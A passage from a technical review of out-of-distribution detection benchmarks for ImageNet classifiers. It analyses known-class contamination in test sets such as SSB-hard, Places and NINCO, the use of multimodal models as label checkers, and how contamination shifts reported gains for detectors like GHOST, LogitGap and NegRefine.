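| About 19,600 near neighbours of the known classes, written by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Both lists | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The true names of the 522 novel classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Distant terms help little because a tayra isn't much like anything on such a list, so a competing term has to be close to "weasel". The 51.2% is the best result for any practical set-up, since no real user would have the true names.

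Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the images well enough but lack the right words. The way they chose the images may favour this result. They kept an image only if people, helped by a GPT-5.4 description, could give it a specific name. GPT-5.4 also wrote the list of near neighbours, which may therefore include names it had suggested to the annotators. The gap between 51.2% and 6.0% remains, but both choices make the novel objects look easier to name than they would be in general.

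### A test made of images that had already fooled people

An image could get into Fi-ImageNet-1k only if a search for a known class had returned it and most of the workers who saw it had agreed that it showed that class. People had therefore already mistaken every image in the set for a known class. A photograph of a tayra that nobody would mistake for a weasel never entered the validation set, so it could not become a test image.

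Unlike the filter behind ImageNet-O, this selection doesn't single out one classifier for a low score. Annotators also checked the selected images for known objects, so the new set isn't full of them. But we can't treat the 65% as the chance that EVA02-L will accept an unfamiliar object. If 1% of novel images were as confusing as these and the rest were like NINCO's, the overall rate would be 17.4%, barely above NINCO's 16.9%.

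The images also come from the same source as the ID images, which limits differences in style, but this alone can't explain the difficulty. ImageNet-OOD also comes from ImageNet's own collection, and even the ResNet-50, which was never trained on ImageNet-21K, does 16 points better on it.

Mistakes in the training labels may contribute, as they may for NINCO's fur seals. The training images went through the same kind of vote, and if 1.3% of them are also OOD, about 17,000 images are affected. Scattered errors, such as a single barb among the electric rays, probably affect a classifier very little, but systematic ones, such as many tayras among the weasels, could harm it substantially. Volkov and colleagues reannotated only the validation set, so the number of such cases is unknown.

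The hardest images may be missing from the set. If a novel animal looked so much like a known one that the ReImageNet annotators also accepted the old label, its image is still among the 48,365 that Rozumnyi and colleagues use as ID.

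## Finding contamination without inspecting every image

Rozumnyi and colleagues had at least two people research each of 2,597 images. The two halves of SSB contain about 100,000 images, so checking them with the same care would take almost 40 times as much work. A program that could find the contaminated images would be very useful.

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it circular to use a program to find contamination in a difficult test set, because the program would need the ability that the set is meant to measure.

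### How far the circularity argument holds

The argument is strongest when the filter is no better than the detectors under test. EVA02-L with its best detector accepts 16.9% of NINCO's images. If researchers had cleaned NINCO with that detector, they would have deleted those images, and the detector would accept none of the rest. A ResNet-50 with its best detector accepts 59.4% of NINCO, so it would accept at least $(59.4 - 16.9)/83.1 \approx 51\%$ of the remaining images. A strong filter can therefore produce a useful test for much weaker detectors, but researchers mostly want to test the newest ones.

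A strong detector may also be a poor filter. On Places, where 59.5% of the audited images contain a known object, the best detector for EVA02-L accepts 25.3% of the images as in-distribution. Even if all of these were contaminated, deleting them would leave a set that is 46% contaminated. A lower threshold would remove more contaminated images but also more clean ones, starting with those that look most like known classes.

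The argument is weaker when the filter has information that the detectors lack. Someone building a test set usually has the source label of each image and can search the web for its origin. Giving SigLIP2-g the true names of the novel classes cut its false positive rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k from 51.2% to 6.0%, so a model that has these names can help build a test that it would fail without them.

However, the names help only with the main object. SigLIP2-g's score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on known names, and each name contributes $e^{s/0.01}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the name. Suppose a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it is 0.02 more similar to "flying fox" than to "orange". Then "flying fox" contributes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as "orange", and if the other names contribute a negligible amount, only 12% of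 the total falls on "orange". The filter would probably keep the image as OOD. Adding the correct label helps the filter identify the bat, but makes it more likely to miss the oranges.

### Multimodal language models as checkers

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text, are an obvious choice of filter. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on ImageNet validation images whose original labels their annotators had rejected. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' new labels on about half of these images. The annotators then reviewed the disputed images with four sets of labels in random order, without knowing which came from GPT-4o, a second model, ImageNet or their own first pass.

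The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer wholly or partly for 52.6% of the disputed images to which they had first given one label, and for 49.5% of those to which they had given several. For the single-label images, they kept their first answer without adding GPT-4o's in only 30.9% of cases and made some other change in the remaining 16.5%. Volkov and colleagues, from the same group, describe the half where the annotators did not adopt GPT-4o's answer as cases in which the annotators had been right, which is too generous for the single-label images. The annotators decided that their first label had been completely wrong for 50.6% of these images, so careful human labels are an imperfect standard for judging a model, at least on images this difficult.

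The study doesn't show that GPT-4o can confirm that an image is OOD, because the annotators had found a known class in every image. Another experiment by Kisel and colleagues included 1,345 images with no known class, and GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list of 1,000 classes for only 16.4% of them. But the prompt required an answer from the list, so even these answers broke the instructions. A fair test would have offered "none of these" as an option.

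In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a more suitable yes-or-no question. They asked Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, whether an image contained a particular object, and repeated this for every class. On COCO, a collection of photographs labelled for 80 mostly common kinds of object, the smaller of two versions found about 90% of the labelled objects, and about 77% of its "yes" answers were right. It tended to miss small or partly hidden objects. When it instead chose objects from a list, it found more of them but also named some that were absent, apparently because they often appear alongside objects that were present.

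A filter that removed 90% of the contaminated images in SSB-hard and no clean ones would cut the contaminated share from 41.6% to about 7%. But filtering may work less well with ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, many of which are much more specialised than COCO's. Xie and colleagues found that quality dropped on a collection with more uncommon and ambiguous classes.

A longer list also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to a fraction $f$ of the questions about absent objects, and its errors are independent, a clean image passes all 1,000 questions with probability $(1-f)^{1000}$. At $f = 0.1\%$, only 37% of clean images pass. To keep 90% of them, $f$ would have to be about 0.01%. The errors would also fall mostly on look-alikes, such as NINCO's fur seals, so the filter would make the test easier as well as smaller.

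Some false alarms come from unclear class names, which are easier to fix. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-VL pick candidates from lists, then answer a yes-or-no question about each one that described the class more clearly. The share of "yes" answers that were correct rose from 77% to 85%, while the share of objects found fell from 90% to 87%. The procedure took about a tenth of the computing time.

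A weaker classifier can still be a useful checker if it makes different mistakes. In Volkov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 matched the new ImageNet labels on 77.6% of the images with a known class, compared with 91.4% for EVA-02 (called EVA02-L by Rozumnyi and colleagues). But on images with one known class and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 35.6%. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's original labels and may have learned some of their errors. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4 slightly, since the annotators saw language models' suggestions while revising the labels.

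Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels images better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. They also warn against letting models label the benchmarks that will evaluate them, because a high score may then only mean that a model's answers match the labeller's. For an OOD test set, the safest use of a model is to flag possible known-class objects for a person to judge. This saves some searching, but someone still has to look at every image that goes into the set.

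### A known class in the fitting data

Some statistical tests need no inspection, but they detect a different fault. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this fault while testing a detector on Tobacco, a collection of scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a network, records how its features change, and measures how far those changes are from the changes for the training documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance.

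The test used memos as the OOD class, but the network had been trained with "memo" as a class, and the detector's fitting data included the training memos. The detector was therefore right to score memos as in-distribution. After Balachandran deleted the class and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 0.911. Simpler detectors also improved, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937. The original network had never seen advertisements in training, and using them as the OOD class gave an AUROC of 0.936.

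This mistake can happen when researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes. They may want a difficult unknown class and choose one the network has already learned. Removing images from the test set can't fix this, because every image in the class is affected.

Balachandran proposes two signs that together should reveal such a leak:

- A supervised classifier that knows which images carry the OOD label can separate them almost perfectly from the ID images, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
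- Detectors fitted only to ID data do badly, with an AUROC below 0.65 for the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbour.

Training should make a known class easy to separate from the others, whereas a difficult novel class should be hard to separate even with labels. For example, no unsupervised detector scored above 0.60 on a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, but the supervised classifier reached only 0.882, so the check did not flag contamination.

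Balachandran tested the rule on 52 settings with four networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| OOD-labelled images | Settings | AUROC of the better detector | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained class or group of classes, left in the fitting data | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| The same classes, removed from the fitting data | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

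Both missed leaks involved the class "cat" in CIFAR-10. The false alarm came from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The 52 settings share only four networks, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent tests. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the share of leaks found runs from 70% to 97%.

The supervised classifier scored at least 0.94 in every setting, leaked or clean, and dropping it from the rule would leave all 52 decisions unchanged. The alarm depended entirely on the unsupervised detectors performing poorly. Across the 20 leaks, the better detector's AUROC averages 0.51, as expected if it couldn't distinguish the leaked class from other ID images. A leak therefore doesn't always produce a score far below chance like the original 0.326.

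The second row of the table shows that the rule detects only leaks into the detector's fitting data. Balachandran removed each class from that data but didn't retrain the network, which had already been trained on the class. The rule correctly raises no alarm, even though these images are ID by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. A test set built this way would pass, and MSP, which needs no fitting data, would still be penalised for recognising the class.

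Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairings of the same four networks with other datasets. It raised one alarm, for the same CIFAR pair as before, and Balachandran concludes that building OOD tests from separate datasets doesn't cause this kind of leak. That seems right, but a test set can contain known classes without raising an alarm. STL-10, one of the OOD sets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the better detector scored 0.80 and 0.77 on it, so the rule raised no alarm even though about 90% of the images probably show a known class. The detectors most likely responded to differences in appearance between the two datasets.

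### Counting neighbours from other classes

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, propose a different check for tests that hold out one class of a dataset. For each image, they find the $k$ images with the most similar features and count how many belong to another class. Their index is the average share,

$$L_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\text{neighbours of image } i \text{ from another class}}{k},$$

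where $m$ is the number of images. A high value means that the classes overlap in the feature space, so a held-out class may lie among the "normal" images and a detector may rank it as more normal than they are.

The index was about 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and between 0.76 and 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. On those two datasets, AUROC fell below 0.5 in 43% to 50% of the tests, so flipping the score would help with some held-out classes and hurt with others. The index was less informative within Fashion-MNIST, where it was almost the same for raw pixels and learned features, although AUROC fell below 0.5 in 3% of the tests with pixels and 23% with learned features.

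Ascárate and colleagues call their index "leakage", but they fit their detectors without the held-out class, so their tests don't have the fault Balachandran looks for. When Balachandran used the index to tell the 20 leaks from the 32 clean settings, it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.995 for Balachandran's own score. But 20 of the clean settings are each paired with a leak and differ from it only in the detector's fitting data. The index doesn't use that data, so it should have the same value for both settings in a pair. The two checks detect different problems, so the result doesn't show that the index fails at its own task.

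### Why both tests miss the orange behind the bat

Both methods represent each image by one list of features and then summarise many images. If the bat dominates the photograph, the photograph's features will probably resemble those of other bat photographs, which carry the same OOD label, so the neighbourhood index will be low. The index would be higher for clean photographs of fur seals among sea lions, so it responds to difficulty rather than to known objects.

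Balachandran's rule would miss the oranges even if many images contained them. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on clean images and can't distinguish contaminated images from ordinary ID images. The measured AUROC is then $0.95 - 0.45p$, where $p$ is the contaminated share, and it falls below 0.65 only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. None of the test sets in the 2023 audit is that contaminated. Real detectors also reject many contaminated images, which keeps the measured AUROC higher. The best detector for EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 0.946 on Places.

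To find the orange, a program has to examine parts of the image separately. Volkov and colleagues' annotation tool drew boxes around possible known objects for annotators to accept, change or delete. Models still often misclassify the object in a box. When Volkov and colleagues cut out the 96,051 boxes in their finished labels, EVA-02 classified 58.0% of them correctly, compared with 91.4% of whole images. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, since a whole image counts as correct if the model names any one of its objects. But even SigLIP2-g, the best of the eight models on this test, misclassified 29% of the cut-out objects.

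## Which test sets papers have used since the audits, and what their claims of progress rest on

No program can yet clean the old test sets reliably, so researchers with a new detector have to choose between those sets and the smaller ones that people have checked. Researchers who adopt a shared benchmark use whichever sets it includes.

### The standard benchmark keeps SSB-hard

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the test sets in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. They proposed a standard selection for ImageNet-1K, with SSB-hard and NINCO in a "near" group and the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O in a "far" group. They found nearness hard to define by meaning because the 1,000 known classes are so varied, so they grouped the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Contamination can push a set into the near group under this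 rule, but SSB-hard probably belongs there anyway, because it was harder than NINCO for EVA02-L even after cleaning.

A detector's score for a group is the unweighted average of its scores on the group's sets. SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, therefore counts as much as NINCO, with 5,879, whereas pooling the images would give SSB-hard 89% of the weight. Still, half of the near score comes from SSB-hard, and the 2023 audit found known objects in 41.6% of that set's images. The same audit proposed NINCO as a replacement for SSB-hard and other sets, but the benchmark added NINCO and kept SSB-hard.

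SSB-hard suited Zhang and colleagues because each of their near groups includes images from the same source as the known classes, which limits differences in style. They also define OOD by an image's single label, so the oranges behind a flying fox don't disqualify the image, but a class such as "pastry dough" is still a problem when "dough" is known. Their version of SSB-hard has 980 classes instead of 1,000. Even if every image in the missing 20 contained a known object, leaving them out would lower the contaminated share by only about one percentage point.

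If contaminated images score like ordinary in-distribution images, a detector that makes no other mistakes would average about 90% AUROC on the near group and 94% on the far group. The best near-group score that Zhang and colleagues report is 82.2%.

They also found that detectors have improved more slowly on the near group. With a ResNet-50, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points on the far group but by only 2.2 on the near group. Contamination explains little of this difference. If ASH had the same lead on clean images in both groups and no lead on contaminated ones, its lead on the near group would be about 9 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near images are harder and that researchers have mostly designed their methods on far ones. The small gains on ImageNet-OOD fit that explanation.

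The choice of test sets also affects which methods later papers try to beat. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard for these tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues picked NNGuide as a main competitor for their method, GHOST, because NNGuide led the leaderboard's ImageNet-1K table.

### Four papers from 2025 and 2026

The four papers below illustrate what researchers do now, but they are too few to show how common each practice is. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) proposes a detector for models that match images with text. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a score called LogitGap.

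| Paper | OOD sets used with ImageNet-1K | What it says about contamination | Uses the audit's cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | NINCO, both halves of SSB, OpenImage-O; in the supplement also Places, SUN, Textures, plants | Calls it "alleged" in older sets | No |
| Ansari and colleagues | NINCO, OpenImage-O, plants, the cleaned images | Drops Places, SUN and Textures because of it | Yes |
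| *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* | NINCO, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD; in the appendix also SSB-hard, Textures, OpenImage-O, plants | Mentions it when describing NINCO and ImageNet-OOD | No |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues | All eleven audited sets, NINCO, ImageNet-OOD, Fi-ImageNet-1k | Says that it inflates false positive rates | Yes |

All four papers use NINCO, and three still use SSB-hard and Textures. The LogitGap paper describes ImageNet-O as showing concepts absent from ImageNet-1K, although the audit found known-class objects in a fifth of its images.

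Ansari and colleagues also examined SUN, a collection of scene photographs that the 2023 audit left out, and found known objects in 26.2% of the images. That is less than half the share in Places, which is surprising because both are collections of scenes. The two collections may contain different scene classes, or the two teams may have used different standards for how much shore an image must show to count as "seashore". A recount of Places by Ansari and colleagues would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

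### GHOST gains much less on Places than on NINCO

GHOST records the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of every feature $d$ for each known class $k$. For a new image, it takes the highest logit, $z_k$, and divides it by the total deviation of the image's features from the averages of the predicted class:

$$S(x) = \frac{z_k}{\sum_d |\phi_d(x)-\mu_{k,d}|/\sigma_{k,d}}.$$

GHOST gives a low score to an image with a high logit but unusual features for its predicted class. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared GHOST with MSP on eight sets. For each set, they drew 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images ten times. The table gives the average AUROC for MAE-H, a large transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K.

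| Test set | Share with a known object | MSP | GHOST | GHOST's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | None intended | 82.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 6.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 8.2 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 86.8% | 91.6% | 4.8 |
| SUN | 26.2% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 1.6 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 74.8% | 81.2% | 6.4 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 79.6% | 83.7% | 4.1 |
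| Places | 59.5% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 0.7 |

GHOST's lead over MSP tends to shrink as contamination rises, with a correlation of about −0.7 across the eight sets. With a second network, a ConvNeXt V2, GHOST leads by 5.9 points on NINCO but trails by 0.5 on Places, where it leads with the first network.

Contamination can't be the only reason GHOST's lead varies across test sets. If GHOST led by 7.5 points on all clean images and had no lead on contaminated ones, its lead would be 3.0 points on Places and 4.4 on SSB-hard. Its actual lead is smaller on Places and larger on SSB-hard. Textures and SUN are about equally contaminated, yet the lead is three times as large on Textures. GHOST seems to help least with scene photographs, regardless of what share contain known objects.

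NNGuide shows the opposite pattern. With ConvNeXt V2, it came last of five methods on NINCO, at 73.7%, and second on Places, at 83.0%, slightly ahead of GHOST. With MAE-H, it was close to chance on NINCO, SSB-hard and Textures but reached about 80% on both Places and SUN. Since SSB-hard and Textures are contaminated too, NNGuide probably does well on Places more because the images show scenes than because they contain known objects. This may also help explain why it did best on Places with EVA02-L.

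GHOST has a clear advantage with both networks on NINCO and OpenImage-O, where known-class objects can explain little of it. A researcher who had tested only on Places would have concluded that GHOST is hardly worth using.

### SSB-hard decides whether LogitGap beats the baseline

LogitGap sorts the logits from highest to lowest, $z_1 \geq z_2 \geq \dots$, and measures how far the highest one stands above the average of the next ones:

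$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}(z_1 - z_j).$$

For ImageNet-1K, the basic version uses the top $N = 200$ logits. The appendix compares it with MSP on the five standard sets, using a ResNet-50. The near-OOD average is this report's own calculation from the separate results.

| Test set | MSP, AUROC | LogitGap, AUROC | LogitGap's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 73.20% | 72.51% | −0.69 |
| NINCO | 82.05% | 82.25% | +0.20 |
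| *Near average* | 77.63% | 77.38% | −0.25 |
| iNaturalist plants | 91.70% | 92.24% | +0.54 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 87.15% | −0.06 |
| OpenImage-O | 88.94% | 89.11% | +0.17 |
| *Average of all five* | 84.62% | 84.65% | +0.03 |

MSP does better on the two contaminated sets and LogitGap on the other three. In the near group, MSP ranks first on average because its lead on SSB-hard is larger than LogitGap's lead on NINCO. MSP also has the better average false positive rate in that group. Across all five sets, LogitGap leads by 0.03 AUROC points. Without SSB-hard, it would lead by 0.21.

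A slight difference on contaminated images would be enough to produce this reversal. If LogitGap led MSP by 0.20 points on the clean images of SSB-hard, as it does on NINCO, its AUROC on the contaminated images would need to be only 1.9 points lower than MSP's.

There is a plausible reason for such a difference. If one class has a logit of 10 and the other 999 have logits of 0, MSP is 0.96 and LogitGap is 10. If a second class also has a logit of 10, MSP drops to 0.49, but LogitGap drops only to 9.95. LogitGap should therefore be more likely than MSP to accept a picture in which a known object competes with something else, which is often correct for a contaminated image. But it would be just as likely to wrongly accept a novel animal that looks like a cross between two known ones. It is impossible to tell from the published scores which kind of image explains why LogitGap lost its lead on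 SSB-hard.

The MSP baseline affects this comparison even more than SSB-hard does. The near averages for the other five older methods in the table match those of Zhang and colleagues to within 0.01 points, so the network is almost certainly the same. For MSP, however, the table gives 77.6%, while Zhang and colleagues report 76.0%. Perhaps the LogitGap experiments divided the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, a common adjustment that changes how MSP ranks images. LogitGap would lead the lower MSP figure by 1.4 points on the near group, even with SSB-hard included.

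The paper's main results, for the image-and-text model CLIP, are less fragile. A version of LogitGap that chooses $N$ automatically comes first on all three test sets, leading the softmax baseline by 2.9 points on NINCO and by 1.9 on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. The order of lower-ranked methods does change between test sets. The softmax baseline beats the highest logit by 1.7 points on ImageNet-O but loses to it by 0.8 on NINCO and 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD.

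Detector rankings can vary widely between contaminated test sets. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on EVA02-L, a different detector came first on each of the five old sets that are more than one third contaminated, whereas Mahalanobis++ came first on three of the four cleaned sets. The old sets also differ in their classes, so contamination may not explain all of the disagreement.

### An improvement that a contaminated set would partly hide

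NegRefine builds on methods that score an image by its similarity to the names of the known classes and to a list of other words, called negative labels. Ansari and colleagues found two faults in these methods that closely resemble the two forms of contamination.

Some negative labels name a kind of known object. "African daisy" was on the list, although "daisy" is a known class, so the detector rejected pictures of daisies. A language model searched the list for such labels and for proper nouns such as "Costa Rica", which matched pictures of beaches. It removed 307 subcategories and 1,749 proper nouns, about 24% of the list.

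Other pictures show a known object together with something else, such as a bee on a tickseed sunflower. CLIP's similarity, multiplied by 100, was 30.2 for "bee" and 31.9 for the flower, so the flower won. NegRefine also tries the phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower", which scored 34.4. It then compares the phrase with the negative label alone:

$$\frac{e^{34.4}}{e^{34.4}+e^{31.9}} \approx 0.92.$$

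If adding "bee" had made no difference, the result would be 0.5. NegRefine calculates this for 25 pairs of labels and adds twice the highest value to the original score.

This correction helps a detector accept images that contain both known and unknown objects. A contaminated test set would penalise it for accepting them, but a clean set has no such images and so shows the full benefit of scoring difficult ID images higher, which allows a stricter threshold. Compared with CSP, the method it builds on, NegRefine gained 4.0 points of AUROC on NINCO, 2.3 on the audit's cleaned images and 0.9 on OpenImage-O, but lost 0.03 on the plants. Ansari and colleagues give no comparison on a contaminated ImageNet test, so it is unknown how much of the gain would have disappeared there.

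Clean sets can distort an average too, as in their headline average gain of 1.8 points. CSP already scored 99.6% on the plants, which left at most 0.4 points to gain. The plants and OpenImage-O, both fairly easy, make up half of the four-set average and supply more than a quarter of the cleaned images, so they determine about 57% of the result.

### Whether to keep the old sets

Many published results exist only for the old sets, which is the best argument for keeping them. Without SSB-hard, new detectors couldn't be compared with those results unless the old methods were rerun, which takes time. But a shared test set doesn't guarantee a fair comparison across papers. MSP's average on the far group is 85.2% in the results of Zhang and colleagues and 89.3% in the LogitGap paper, apparently for the same ResNet-50. Researchers who want a reliable comparison have to rerun at least the main baselines,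 and they can run them on a clean set at the same time.

SSB-hard is also large and varied, with 49,000 images and 980 classes, compared with NINCO's 64 classes. With that many images, the margin of error on EVA02-L's best false positive rate of 33.1% is only 0.4 percentage points. That precision is of limited use, because the best rate on the cleaned sample is about 9 points lower. Variety is a stronger reason to keep SSB-hard, though ImageNet-OOD now has 637 classes from the same source, none of them animals.

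Researchers can avoid the main fault of the old sets and still compare their results with earlier work by reporting results on both the full set and the cleaned images, as Rozumnyi and colleagues do. Scoring another 2,715 images takes little extra computing.

This solution is limited by the small size of the cleaned samples. The SSB-hard sample has only 208 images, so a false positive rate of 24% has a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to separate most competing detectors. Pooling all 2,715 images is more precise but mixes easy plants with difficult ImageNet classes. Inspecting another 4,000 images from SSB-hard would probably yield about 2,000 more clean ones and reduce the margin to less than 2 points. This would take less than a tenth of the work of checking the whole set.
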